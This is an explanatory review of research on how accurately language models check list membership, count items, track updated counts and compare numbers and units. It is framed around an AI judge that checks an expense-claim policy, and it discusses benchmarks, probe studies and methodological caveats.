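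However, this evidence is weaker for yes-or-no questions. Disabling those heads cut the model's accuracy at picking out an item to 22.5%, but its accuracy at checking whether a matching item was present stayed at 98.6%. The model evidently checks for presence some other way, which the researchers did not identify. Also, their tasks asked about categories ("is there a fruit?"), whereas Hergert and colleagues asked about exact words.

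A few templates produced no errors on any question with any model. One presents the list as "character sequences", with each name in single quotation marks inside braces, followed by a question about whether the set includes a particular character sequence. Another is a Python program with a separate function for the membership test. No model perfectly handled a template that sounds just as clear, "Does the set [North, South, West, East] include the string North?" No template in the simpler English class was perfect on all seven models.

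So the models could do the task, and with the right wording they answered every question correctly. But these templates were the best of 2,880, chosen after the results were known, and the 3,024 questions reduce to 240 when order is ignored, all from 22 sets. Anyone who wants to use a template with a perfect score should first test it on new lists. The results also don't identify one good style, because the features that helped one model often hurt another.

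### Two models rarely fail together

The seven models' errors overlapped less than Hergert and colleagues had expected. On a scale where 0 means that two models' errors are independent and 1 means that they coincide completely, most pairs scored above 0 but fairly low. Only the two 70B Llama models, which are close relatives, had strongly similar errors. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) similarly reports that seven models gave different patterns of wrong answers to identical counting prompts.

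This makes a second model a better check than a second run of the same model. If two models from different families disagree about whether "travel" is on the list, the company can review the claim. But their errors overlap more than chance would predict, so multiplying the two error rates would underestimate how often both models are wrong.

### When the item resembles the list

If a judge checks a claim for "lodging" against a list of meals, travel and books, the correct answer is "no", but "lodging" looks like it belongs. Hergert and colleagues found more false positives on removed members than on intruders for five of the seven models. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly answered "yes" for 0.134% of removed members and 0.004% of intruders. They call it semantic leakage when a word's meaning influences an answer that should depend only on whether the word is in the list.

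The text lists Llama-3.1-70B as the only exception, but in the table Llama-3.3-70B also has a slightly lower rate on removed members (0.073% against 0.076%). The comparison is also flawed because the questions about removed members cover all 22 sets, including the unrelated ones, where the missing word doesn't resemble the others, while the questions about intruders cover only 16. Comparing the same 16 sets would better isolate the effect of meaning.

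The term comes from research on open-ended text. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a study by Gonen and colleagues, who found across 13 models that irrelevant words in a prompt pull the output toward related themes. *Guilt by Association* (2026) shows that this happens even when the irrelevant word concerns someone else. One of its prompts says that Henry likes koalas and then asks for Michael's favorite food, and the mention of koalas still affects the completion. *Can You Keep a Secret?* also cites a study by Smilga in which larger models leaked more. But the largest models had very low false positive rates in the membership test, so model size may affect the two tasks differently.

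Relatedness can also reduce errors. With the simpler English templates, all seven models made fewer errors on sets of related words than on sets of unrelated words, an effect Hergert and colleagues call semantic boosting. One plausible reason is that a tendency to say "yes" to related words gives the right answer when the word is on the list. The mix of questions probably also explains part of the difference. True members make up 80% of the questions about unrelated sets but only 67% of those about related sets, because only related sets have intruders. For a model like Mistral, whose errors are almost all on true members, this alone would make the error rate a sixth lower on related sets than on unrelated ones.

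For numbers in the simpler Python prompts, the effect was reversed for most models, which made more errors on related numbers, such as 100, 102, 104 and 106, than on unrelated ones. The two 70B Llama models still made fewer errors on the related numbers.

### Operations on two sets

An earlier benchmark had already found large effects of meaning, in harder tasks and with older models. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE*, gave seven models two sets, A and B, and asked for one of four results:

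- the union, which contains everything in A or B
- the intersection, which contains everything in both
- the difference, which contains everything in A but not in B
- the symmetric difference, which contains everything in exactly one of the two

Each operation combines many membership tests, and one wrong element makes the whole answer wrong. Each set had 2, 4, 8 or 16 elements, either words or numbers, and the researchers tried every prompt format on 50 random pairs of sets. Some formats asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some included worked examples.

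Average accuracy ranged from 58.6% for Mistral Small to 85.1% for GPT-3.5. The models were best at the union (88.9%), followed by the difference (73.0%), the intersection (71.2%) and the symmetric difference (65.3%). Set size mattered even more. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with two elements per set to 54.4% with sixteen. If each answer at that size took 16 independent membership tests, 54.4% would correspond to about 96% accuracy on each test. This conversion is rough because the models also had to write out the resulting set.

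Intersections of number sets were especially hard, with an accuracy of 57.9% compared with 82.9% for words. In a closer analysis of 16,000 such intersections, about 97% of the 5,427 wrong answers listed one to three numbers as shared when the sets had none in common. These are false positives, unlike most of the errors in the later study. This may be partly because some prompts didn't include the fact that the answer could be empty. In one format without worked examples, including it raised accuracy on number sets from 80.6% to 84.9%.

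Akhbari and colleagues also built "deceptive sets". They filled A with words from one category, such as mammals, and B with words from another, such as vehicles, then swapped half of the words between the two sets. The swap puts similar words in different sets without changing how to compute an intersection. They tested only Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on these sets. It was right 91.8% of the time before the swap and 71.9% after it, compared with 81.1% for random words. On intersections, it scored 50.1% after the swap, compared with 86.7% for random words.

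In one case the model had to remove the elements of {abaca, marijuana} from {ganja, kenaf}. The two sets share no words, so the answer is {ganja, kenaf}, but the model returned only "kenaf", in effect treating "ganja" and "marijuana" as the same element.

Accepting a near match is sometimes right. If an employee files a claim under "hotel" and the list says "lodging", many companies would want the judge to accept it. But for a list of approved suppliers or drug names, the rule should exclude near matches. A rule that depends on a list should specify whether synonyms count. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and the tester has no ground truth.

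### Longer lists

Real lists often have far more than four entries. Hergert and colleagues mention that errors increased with set size in preliminary experiments, but give no figures. The best evidence on longer lists comes from a memory test that psychologists use on people. Participants study words such as bed, rest, tired and dream, and many later mistakenly remember seeing the word sleep. A language model still has the list in its prompt when it answers, so for a model this tests whether it can judge membership when a missing word is closely related to the listed ones.

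de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 themed lists in one message and then asked about 168 words, one at a time, using 30 variants of the prompt. The models answered with a single letter and without written reasoning.

| Model | Missed members | False "yes", unrelated words | False "yes", tempting words |
|---|---|---|---|
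| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.7% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

People accept the tempting words about 70% of the time. The larger models almost never did, and two of them erred only by missing members. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which answered "yes" to related non-members more often here than on the short lists (6.8% against 1.5% for 8B, and 1.1% against 0.03% for 70B). The longer lists or the stronger temptation may explain this. Each list has only one tempting word, so the last column is based on very few words.

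Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, the commercial model that graded the health answers in the study of Google's overviews. GPT-4.1 recognized every word on the 120-word list, but it also answered "yes" to 5.3% of ordinary absent words and 11.4% of the tempting ones. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected all the tempting words. It seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 is worse at reading a list than models of that size. The prompt told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment, which may have encouraged GPT-4.1 to make the mistakes people make in such experiments.

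A second test by Cao and colleagues used pairs, which are common in compliance. For example, a company might keep a list of which employees may order from which suppliers, and an employee and a supplier can both be on the list without being paired. GPT-4.1 received 980 pairs of invented objects and locations. The questions whose correct answer was "no" combined an object and a location that each appeared in the list, but never together. The model wrongly accepted 16.9% of these combinations when each object and location occurred in only one pair, and 52.5% when each occurred in 20 pairs. It recognized at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases.

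The false positive rate was high partly because the researchers put all 1,960 questions into one continuous conversation. It rose from 12.7% among the first 280 questions to 64.9% among the last 280. A judge that gets a fresh prompt for each case would avoid that increase. But even 12.7% is far higher than any rate in the four-element study, and false positives are the more worrying error for a company that wants to stop unauthorized orders.

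Performance may also collapse beyond a certain length. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B rejected every tempting word when the list was short. In a separate test, the model retrieved information from its prompt almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing items and failed almost completely with more than 200. Retrieving a fact is a different task from checking a list, and this is one small model, so 100 items is not a general limit.

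All these lists stay the same. If entries are added and removed over the course of a log, the model also has to track the changes, which is closer to counting.

### What the newest models would score

The error rates in the study by Hergert and colleagues describe quick answers by older models. All seven were open-weight models from 2024 or January 2025, and none was among the strongest commercial systems of the time. None used a reasoning mode, and the one-word limit kept them from going through the list in writing, even briefly.

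Nobody appears to have replicated these results on models released in 2026. The two themed-list studies tested GPT-4.1, which was released in 2025, and six older open models. Current systems probably have lower error rates on lists of four words, since several older models already scored above 99%. Error rates on the long list of pairs are harder to predict because nobody seems to have tested it with a reasoning mode.

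Running the full grid took the equivalent of about 140 days on one Nvidia H100 processor. Testing how a company's own judge handles its own list takes much less computing. The company can use a short script to write a few thousand questions, including near matches and different orderings of the list, and test them with the exact prompt the judge will see.

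## How often do models miscount?

The expense rule allows no more than three claims a week, so a judge has to count the employee's entries in the log. To find "travel" on a list, a model only has to match one word, but to count correctly it has to include every entry exactly once. A miscount changes the verdict only if it puts the total on the wrong side of the limit, so a judge that counts seven claims as six still refuses the claim. When a rule says "no more than", counting too few can only cause a wrong approval (a false positive), and counting too many can only cause a wrong refusal (a false negative).

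The best-known counting failure is that, until recently, models confidently gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model receives the word as a few tokens, not ten letters. In the English inputs of *SyntaxBench* (2026), a token covers about 3.2 characters on average. Tokenization may not be the whole explanation, and Xu and Ma's *LLM The Genius Paradox* treats it as one popular conjecture alongside architecture and training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families and found accuracy close to the 33% that guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". By November 2025 the leading models got "strawberry" right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on misspelled and made-up words,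 and suggests that their makers had trained them on the "strawberry" question. Few compliance rules depend on letters, though, and tokenization doesn't cause the same problem for counting items in a list, because each item has at least one token of its own.

### Three to fifteen items

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, by Ait Hou and colleagues, has the test most like the expense rule. They gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and told them to return only one integer. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings such as "7nyh5". There were 20 lists for each combination of length and item type, and all the models used greedy decoding.

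| Model | 3 common words | 4 | 10 | 11 | 15 | Error rate, all 1,300 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95% | 95% | 75% | 20% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 95% | 65% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 100% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
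| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

Checking a limit of three depends most on telling three entries from four. Four of the seven models made no mistakes on the 40 lists of three or four common words, although their true error rates could still be as high as 7%. OLMo got nine of the 20 lists of four words wrong.

Models made far more errors on longer lists, but accuracy did not fall steadily with length. Qwen 32B counted all twenty of the 10-word lists correctly, so a test at that length alone would have found no errors. It counted only one of the 11-word lists correctly, and its usual answer was 12. Its accuracy was 75% at length 12, 25% at 13, 85% at 14 and zero at 15, where it tended to answer 14. It often replaces an odd number with an even neighbor. Qwen 14B, Gemma and R1-Distill have a similar weakness. OLMo's wrong answers concentrate on a few mid-sized numbers,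 and Llama nearly always counts too few.

These patterns would lead to different errors in checking "no more than" rules. On common words, 99% of Llama's wrong answers were too low, so almost all its errors would be approving things it should refuse. Only 11% of Qwen 72B's wrong answers were too low, so it would mostly refuse things it should approve. Qwen 32B tends to answer 12 for a list of 11, which is harmless if the limit is ten, because both numbers are over it. But if the limit is 14, a model that answers 14 for a list of 15 wrongly approves the list.

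The number of tokens per item doesn't by itself explain these errors. At length 15, the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings may be easier to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokens.

Accuracy can also depend on where the list appears. When the researchers put the items into a paragraph about warehouse inventory, Qwen 32B's accuracy fell to 13% on lists of even length and roughly zero on lists of odd length. A judge that reads running text or an untidy log may therefore miscount more often than models did in tests with bracketed lists.

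### A readable count and a wrong answer

One might assume that a model answers 12 because it lost track of the items. To test this, Ait Hou and colleagues looked at the model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long vector of numbers for every token. The final vector at the last position of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Call this vector h. A linear probe is a formula that tries to predict the count from it:

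predicted count = w · h + b

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on four fifths of 520 lists of common words. They then applied the formula to the remaining fifth, rounded each result to the nearest integer, and repeated the procedure until they had tested every list.

The probe gave the correct count for 92% to 98% of lists, depending on the model, while the models were right on 30% to 89%. On the lists that a model had miscounted, the probe still gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time. A probe fitted to shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true length would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. On the 11-word lists, Qwen 32B was right 5% of the time and the probe 85%.

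This suggests that the error arises late, when the model converts what it has computed into an answer, and not while it reads the list. A second technique, the logit lens, supports this. It applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to the vectors from earlier layers. The researchers made the models begin their answer with "1" and looked at the second digit. In a sample of failures from Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, the middle layers favored the correct digit and the late layers switched to the wrong one. For lists of 11 items, Qwen 32B's final probabilities were 0.885 for "2" and 0.111 for the correct digit, "1". Other researchers have also found correct counts inside models that answer wrongly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports this for counting letters, and *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and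 Outputs* (2026) reports it for counting copies of the same word.

A probe can extract the right number from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that number or "knows" it. The common words in the paper's examples are also single tokens, so each extra item makes the prompt exactly one token longer. The probe might therefore be measuring prompt length rather than a count of the items. A probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right, so it can't be measuring an open-ended tally.

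Adjusting the late layers doesn't help much, though it should if those layers spoil a correct count. Reversing the sign of one late-layer component's output and halving it repaired 20% to 25% of the failures at lengths 11, 13 and 15 in the two smaller Qwen models, and about 5% in Gemma. Across the full test, the same change to Qwen 32B corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

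Prompts that required models to list the items before giving the total worked far better. With them, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B all reached at least 97% accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items. When OLMo answered directly, it got almost none of the longer lists of common words right. A company could similarly have its judge write a numbered list of the employee's claims before deciding. Choosing a reasoning model may not be enough, since R1-Distill writes out its reasoning before answering and still got half of the 1,300 lists wrong.

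### Counting up to twenty, but losing the last few items

Newer models have done much better at direct counting. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in a sequence without written reasoning. Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion, and larger models were also at or near 100%. The 9-billion-parameter model apparently counted lists of up to 20 items without mistakes, while the older Qwen 32B failed at 11 items.

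The reported accuracies call for caution, partly because they cover only lengths of 5, 10 and 20, which exclude the odd numbers above ten on which Qwen 32B did worst. Each question also came after three worked examples, and the paper doesn't specify whether the example lists differed in length from the test list. If they had the same length, a model could have copied the answer. Zhang and colleagues used counting only as a control task, so they had less reason to rule this out.

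The paper's main finding is that models that count well can still be bad at locating items. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four 27% of the time. It also usually misidentified the second-to-last of two branches in a Python program, which is just the first branch. In lists of 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B found the item at a given position 83.9% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% when it was counted from the end. A rule about "the last three claims" or "the second-to-last approval" depends on this kind of lookup, so a good counting score is no reason to trust a model to judge whether the rule was followed.

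Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model attaches a running number to each item as it reads. The last item's number would then be the total, which the model could report without further calculation. To find the third item from the end, it would have to subtract one position from another, which is harder to do in a single pass. Ait Hou's probe results are compatible with this, since they also suggest the count is available before the model starts to answer. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on the locating tasks rose from 63% to 94%.

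### Cities, chemicals and emojis

So far the items have mostly been words or letters. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested whether the type of item affects how well models count. Their benchmark, WhatCounts, has lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's full names, phone numbers and emojis. Vertical bars separate the items, there are no duplicates, and the model has to count every item. The prompt shows a list and then asks, for example, how many cities are in it.

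They define the semantic gap of a model m as

gap(m) = max Acc(m, e) − min Acc(m, e)

where e ranges over the six kinds of item and Acc(m, e) is the share of lists of that kind that the model counts exactly right. A model that handles all six kinds equally well has a gap of zero. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, along with the results of two control experiments. The basic gaps follow from the control results and the reported differences.

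| Model | Basic question | Prompt names the separator | Each item already in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Some of these differences could be chance. Apart from rounding, all the gaps are multiples of 1/80, so each accuracy was apparently measured on 80 lists. An accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 80), or 5.6 points. Even if a model's true accuracy is the same in all six cases, the highest of the six estimates exceeds the lowest by about 2.5 standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce an average gap of up to 14 points. The gap for o3 is far too large to be explained this way, and Claude's probably is too, but DeepSeek's and Kimi's are not clearly different from zero.

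The models that counted best on average also had the largest gaps in accuracy between kinds of items, such as cities and chemicals. Ríos-García and colleagues find this surprising, but list length, which ranges from about ten items to more than 600, may partly explain it. A model that miscounts nearly every long list, whatever it contains, has less room for such gaps.

Most of the paper describes experiments that test possible explanations for the gap. Some tested whether the models could tell where one item ended and the next began. Naming the separator made little difference, and neither did putting each item in its own tags, except for DeepSeek. When the models were asked to add the tags themselves, all except o3 did this more accurately than they counted. So the models could mostly find the items but had trouble adding them up, though tagging was also more accurate for some kinds of item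 than for others.

Another possible cause is the number of tokens. A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and an emoji about 3. The researchers therefore built lists with equal numbers of tokens (about 100, 1,000 or 10,000) and found gaps above 25 points for every model. But a list of 1,000 tokens holds about 24 chemical names or hundreds of emojis, so the gaps may arise because fewer items are easier to count. The random strings in Ait Hou's test are better evidence against tokenization as the cause, because the number of items stayed the same.

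The researchers also shuffled the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of its meaning but leaves the count unchanged. Accuracy changed substantially, especially for the stronger model. They take this as evidence that meaning affects counting. But when they shuffled the tokens and also named the separator, the results were close to those for the original lists, and they conclude in their appendix that the models respond to the distribution of tokens "rather than the meaning". So there is good evidence that the kind of item matters, at least for o3 and Claude, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that semantic content is responsible.

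Raising o3's reasoning effort hardly changed its accuracy and tended to widen its gap. When the researchers turned three of the models into agents that could run Python and had to submit a list together with its length, accuracy rose, but the gap also widened. Python counts emojis as reliably as cities, so the wider gap may come from how the models use it. As with Gemini's scripts for long sums, a model can skip the tool or miscopy the data, here by dropping an item from the list it puts into its program. A company that wants an exact count should therefore have its own software, not a language model, pass the log to the counting program.

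More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, so the models seem to be estimating on long lists. Limits also tend to be round numbers, and a judge that estimates 104 entries as 100 will approve a log that breaks a limit of 100. Further training can also affect counting. Other researchers had trained versions of an older model, Tulu 2 13B, on 60,000 additional examples unrelated to counting. Overall accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%, but in one version accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to 30% while accuracy on addresses fell from 16% to 9%. Some of that is noise, but the changes suggest that a company should retest its judge's counting after every model update, even one that seems unrelated to counting.

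### Counts that change

A log may record changes as well as entries. If an employee files four claims and withdraws one, the judge has to report three claims, although the log shows four. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested how well 18 models track such changes. Each question gave a starting state followed by three, five or seven updates, and the model had to answer without writing out its steps. Permissions, inventories and numbers of meetings had 30 questions each.

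The models gave the correct set of permissions about 63% of the time and the correct inventory 64.6% of the time, but the correct number of meetings only 34.1% of the time, even though each update changed that number by one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74 of the 90 questions right, and the small Falcon3-1B got 6. Counts were probably harder than permissions because only the last change to a permission matters. If an administrator grants write access, revokes it and grants it again, a model that uses only the last step still gets the right answer. A model that misses any update to a count gets the wrong answer unless another mistake cancels the error.

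Another set of 60 questions resembles a log with several employees. Three people start with some points, then gain, lose or transfer them, and the model must give one person's final total. The models got 31.7% of these right, compared with 84.9% for a single addition or subtraction. Accuracy was 52.4% when only one update affected the person in question, 32.2% when two did, and 18.2% when four or more did. In longer versions with at least 50 updates, no model exceeded 10%.

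These low scores depend heavily on the answer format. The models could write at most 16 tokens, and the scoring software accepted only responses containing exactly one integer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because it started explaining and hit the limit every time. It got all 60 right from the same prompt when the limit was 512 tokens and the software scored the last number. When Hou and colleagues told the models to write out their steps and put the answer on the last line, overall accuracy rose from 31.7% to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got every question right.

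They didn't repeat this experiment with the meeting and permission questions, so nobody knows how far the 34.1% would rise. That figure probably includes some cut-off answers, since the meeting questions had the same 16-token limit that 217 of the 1,080 responses to the points questions reached.

### Why the results disagree

Depending on the study, language models count 20 items almost perfectly or fail at 11. The age of the models explains part of the difference. Ait Hou and colleagues mainly tested models from 2024, while Qwen3.5 is newer and did better with far fewer parameters. But age can't explain everything, because o3 is also newer than most of those models and still had a gap of 41 points.

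List length is a better explanation for o3's errors. Its score combines lists of around ten items with lists of around 600, and nobody has reported near-perfect direct counts for lists of around 600. But length doesn't explain all of its errors, because the models in WhatCounts made mistakes on the hardest kinds of item even with 7 to 17 items. *The Position Curse* also used simpler items (letters and ordinary words).

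The answer format probably matters most. The OLMo model miscounts almost every list of ten or more words when it answers directly, but gets at least 97% right when it lists the items first. Zhang and colleagues didn't let their models list the items, but they did show them three solved examples, which the other studies did not. No study has varied the model, length, items and format together, so we can't say how much each one contributes.

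The figures for three and four items are the most relevant to the expense claim, and most models from 2024 already made few or no mistakes at those lengths. But in all the tests on fixed lists, models had to count every item. A judge of expense claims first has to pick out the entries with the right name and week from everyone else's. If it skips one of four, it will report three even if it counts the rest correctly. The error rates from the fixed-list tests don't include that mistake.

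## How often do models get a comparison wrong?

Checking whether 68.50 is at most 75 looks like the easiest part of the expense rule, but it still takes a judge four steps. It has to read both values, put them on one scale if their units differ, decide which is larger, and treat a claim for exactly 75 euros the way the rule intends. Let v be the value, L the limit, and s_v and s_L the sizes of their units. The claim complies with an "at most" rule if

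s_v · v ≤ s_L · L

and with an "under" rule if the left side is strictly smaller. When both amounts are in euros, the units cancel. If the receipt says 6,850 cents, s_v is 0.01 and the judge has to work out that this is 68.50 euros. For two short numbers, published error rates run from zero to about 50%, mostly depending on how much of this work the question leaves to the model.

### Two plain numbers

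*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit. The model had to complete sentences such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". It chose wrongly in 5.6% of the 13,392 pairs. The error rate was 6% for pairs that differ in the units digit, 3% for those that differ in the tens and 8% for those that differ in the hundreds.

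The model made the most mistakes when the numbers were hundreds apart, even though 171 and 172 might seem harder to tell apart than 171 and 971. Levy and Geva attribute this to the model representing a number digit by digit and sometimes misreading one digit. Their probes recovered all the digits of a number about 91% of the time, while a probe for the whole value almost never succeeded. If they are right, a judge with this weakness could approve a claim for 971 euros against a limit of 171 about as easily as a claim for 172.

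However, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report in a footnote to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Their models include a Llama of the same size as Levy and Geva's but slightly newer. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of pairs. The first digit usually shows which of two random numbers of equal length is larger, whereas Levy and Geva's pairs always differ in only one digit. The 5.6% figure therefore comes from an older model tested on unusually hard pairs.

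*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse scores for decimals. Its benchmark covers 41 combinations of task and number format, including returning the larger of two decimals. The table shows the accuracy of three small models, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The number of digits is counted in whichever part is longer, before or after the decimal point.

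| Model | Up to 10 digits, no examples | Up to 10 digits, five examples | 61–100 digits, no examples | 61–100 digits, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 68% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 88% | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 100% | 43% | 64% |

Several of these scores are below the 50% that a model would get by picking a number at random and copying it correctly, so bad comparisons can't be the only cause. The model had to write out the larger number in full, and the software marked the answer wrong if a single digit was missing. On the longest decimals, models often wrote a number of the wrong length. With five examples, Qwen2's score on the shorter decimals rose from 68% to 100%, so it could evidently already compare them, and its earlier errors had another cause, perhaps the form of the answer.

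Many of the benchmark's ordinary comparisons are also easy, because the two numbers often differ in length and a model can pick the longer one. The researchers therefore added a harder version for whole numbers and decimals, in which both numbers have the same length and start with the same digits, like 12949 and 12961. A company testing its judge needs pairs like these too.

### 5.7 × 10² or 580?

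Accuracy drops sharply when the two numbers are in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner wrote 11,200 problems that compare a number in ordinary form with one in scientific notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" The numbers have between two and nine digits before the decimal point. They kept 1,600 problems for the final test and used the rest for training and tuning. Each model saw one solved example and answered directly under greedy decoding.

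They also trained linear probes on the activations of the seven open models, much as Ait Hou and colleagues did for counts. One probe predicts the logarithm of a number from the activations at its last token. For Mistral-7B, this probe's median error was about 2.3% on the synthetic questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A second probe predicts which of the two numbers is larger from the activations at the end of the question. The third column of the table shows its accuracy, and the last two columns show the results of training the models on the task.

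| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Answer after ordinary training | Answer after training with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
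| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The two scores near 50% hardly measure comparison, because Llama-2 and Mistral almost always gave the number in one position, whatever its value. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched to the other position on every question. The swap barely changed GPT-4.1's answers, so its errors are probably failures to compare. GPT-4.1 made errors at every distance between the numbers, but made the most when the numbers were close. For pairs within about 7% of each other, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were right only 75% to 85% of the time, even with several examples, and the small models scored close to chance.

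The size probe couldn't reliably identify the larger number in such pairs either, because 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the probe's typical error. The second probe is better evidence that the model has the information it needs. Its result resembles the finding that probes can read correct counts from models that answer wrongly.

On average, the probes were right 96% of the time and the open models 57%. This comparison favors the probes, which learned from 8,000 solved problems, while the models saw one solved problem. After training on the same 8,000 problems, the models averaged 92%. Their earlier errors may have come more from a lack of training on the question than from an inability to express information they already contained.

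The researchers' own fix adds a second goal to this training. The usual training loss, L_LM, falls as the model gives the correct text a higher probability. They combined it with the loss of the second probe, L_cls, which falls as the activations make the larger number easier to identify:

L_total = L_LM + 0.02 · L_cls

The method raised the average from 91.6% to 94.8%, removing more than a third of the remaining errors. The abstract describes this 3.2-point gain as an improvement "over base models", but the base models averaged 57%. Llama-3.1 answered ten fewer of the 1,600 questions correctly. The training and test questions share one template, so the method might help less when a limit appears in the middle of a policy document.

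### Why would a model think 9.11 is larger than 9.9?

The most famous comparison error is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Number Cookbook* (2024) opens with it as an example of a surprising mistake, and the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still attributes it to state-of-the-art models. Neither reports how often any model makes this mistake.

Ni blames tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, and wrongly picks 9.11 as the larger number. Ni considers this a failure of representation, meaning that the model never forms a correct internal value for the number.

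There is some evidence that tokenization affects arithmetic. Yang and Hu's team trained models from scratch with tokenizers that group one, two or three digits, and the three-digit version did worst at addition. But the errors in Levy and Geva's test can't come from splitting numbers, because Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999. Splitting a number also evidently doesn't destroy the information about its size, since the probes in the mixed-notation study ordered the numbers correctly more than 93% of the time in every open model, including Mistral, which gives each digit its own token.

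Neither study tested pairs like 9.11 and 9.9, so the token "11" could still mislead a model even when it has the correct values available. Training on many release notes may also contribute, because software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. Both explanations imply that writing 9.90 instead of 9.9 should help, since 90 is larger than 11. Companies can easily do this with amounts of money.

Ni also tested newer models on *Number Cookbook* tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni takes this as support for the tokenization account, but these models differ in far more than their tokenizers. The survey reports average accuracy over all the tasks, but not accuracy on comparisons alone. It also needs careful reading because it credits *Number Cookbook* to the wrong people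 and its reference list still contains a reminder to check who wrote another benchmark.

### Centimeters and meters

Units pose the same problem as scientific notation, because the larger numeral may belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measure how close a question is by its margin. With numerals r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂,

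margin = log₁₀(r₁ · s₁) − log₁₀(r₂ · s₂)

The margin is the log₁₀ of the first quantity minus the log₁₀ of the second, with both in the same unit, so it is positive if the first is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is log₁₀ 1.10 − log₁₀ 1.20, or about −0.04. The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. They also tended to do worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units than when it used only one system.

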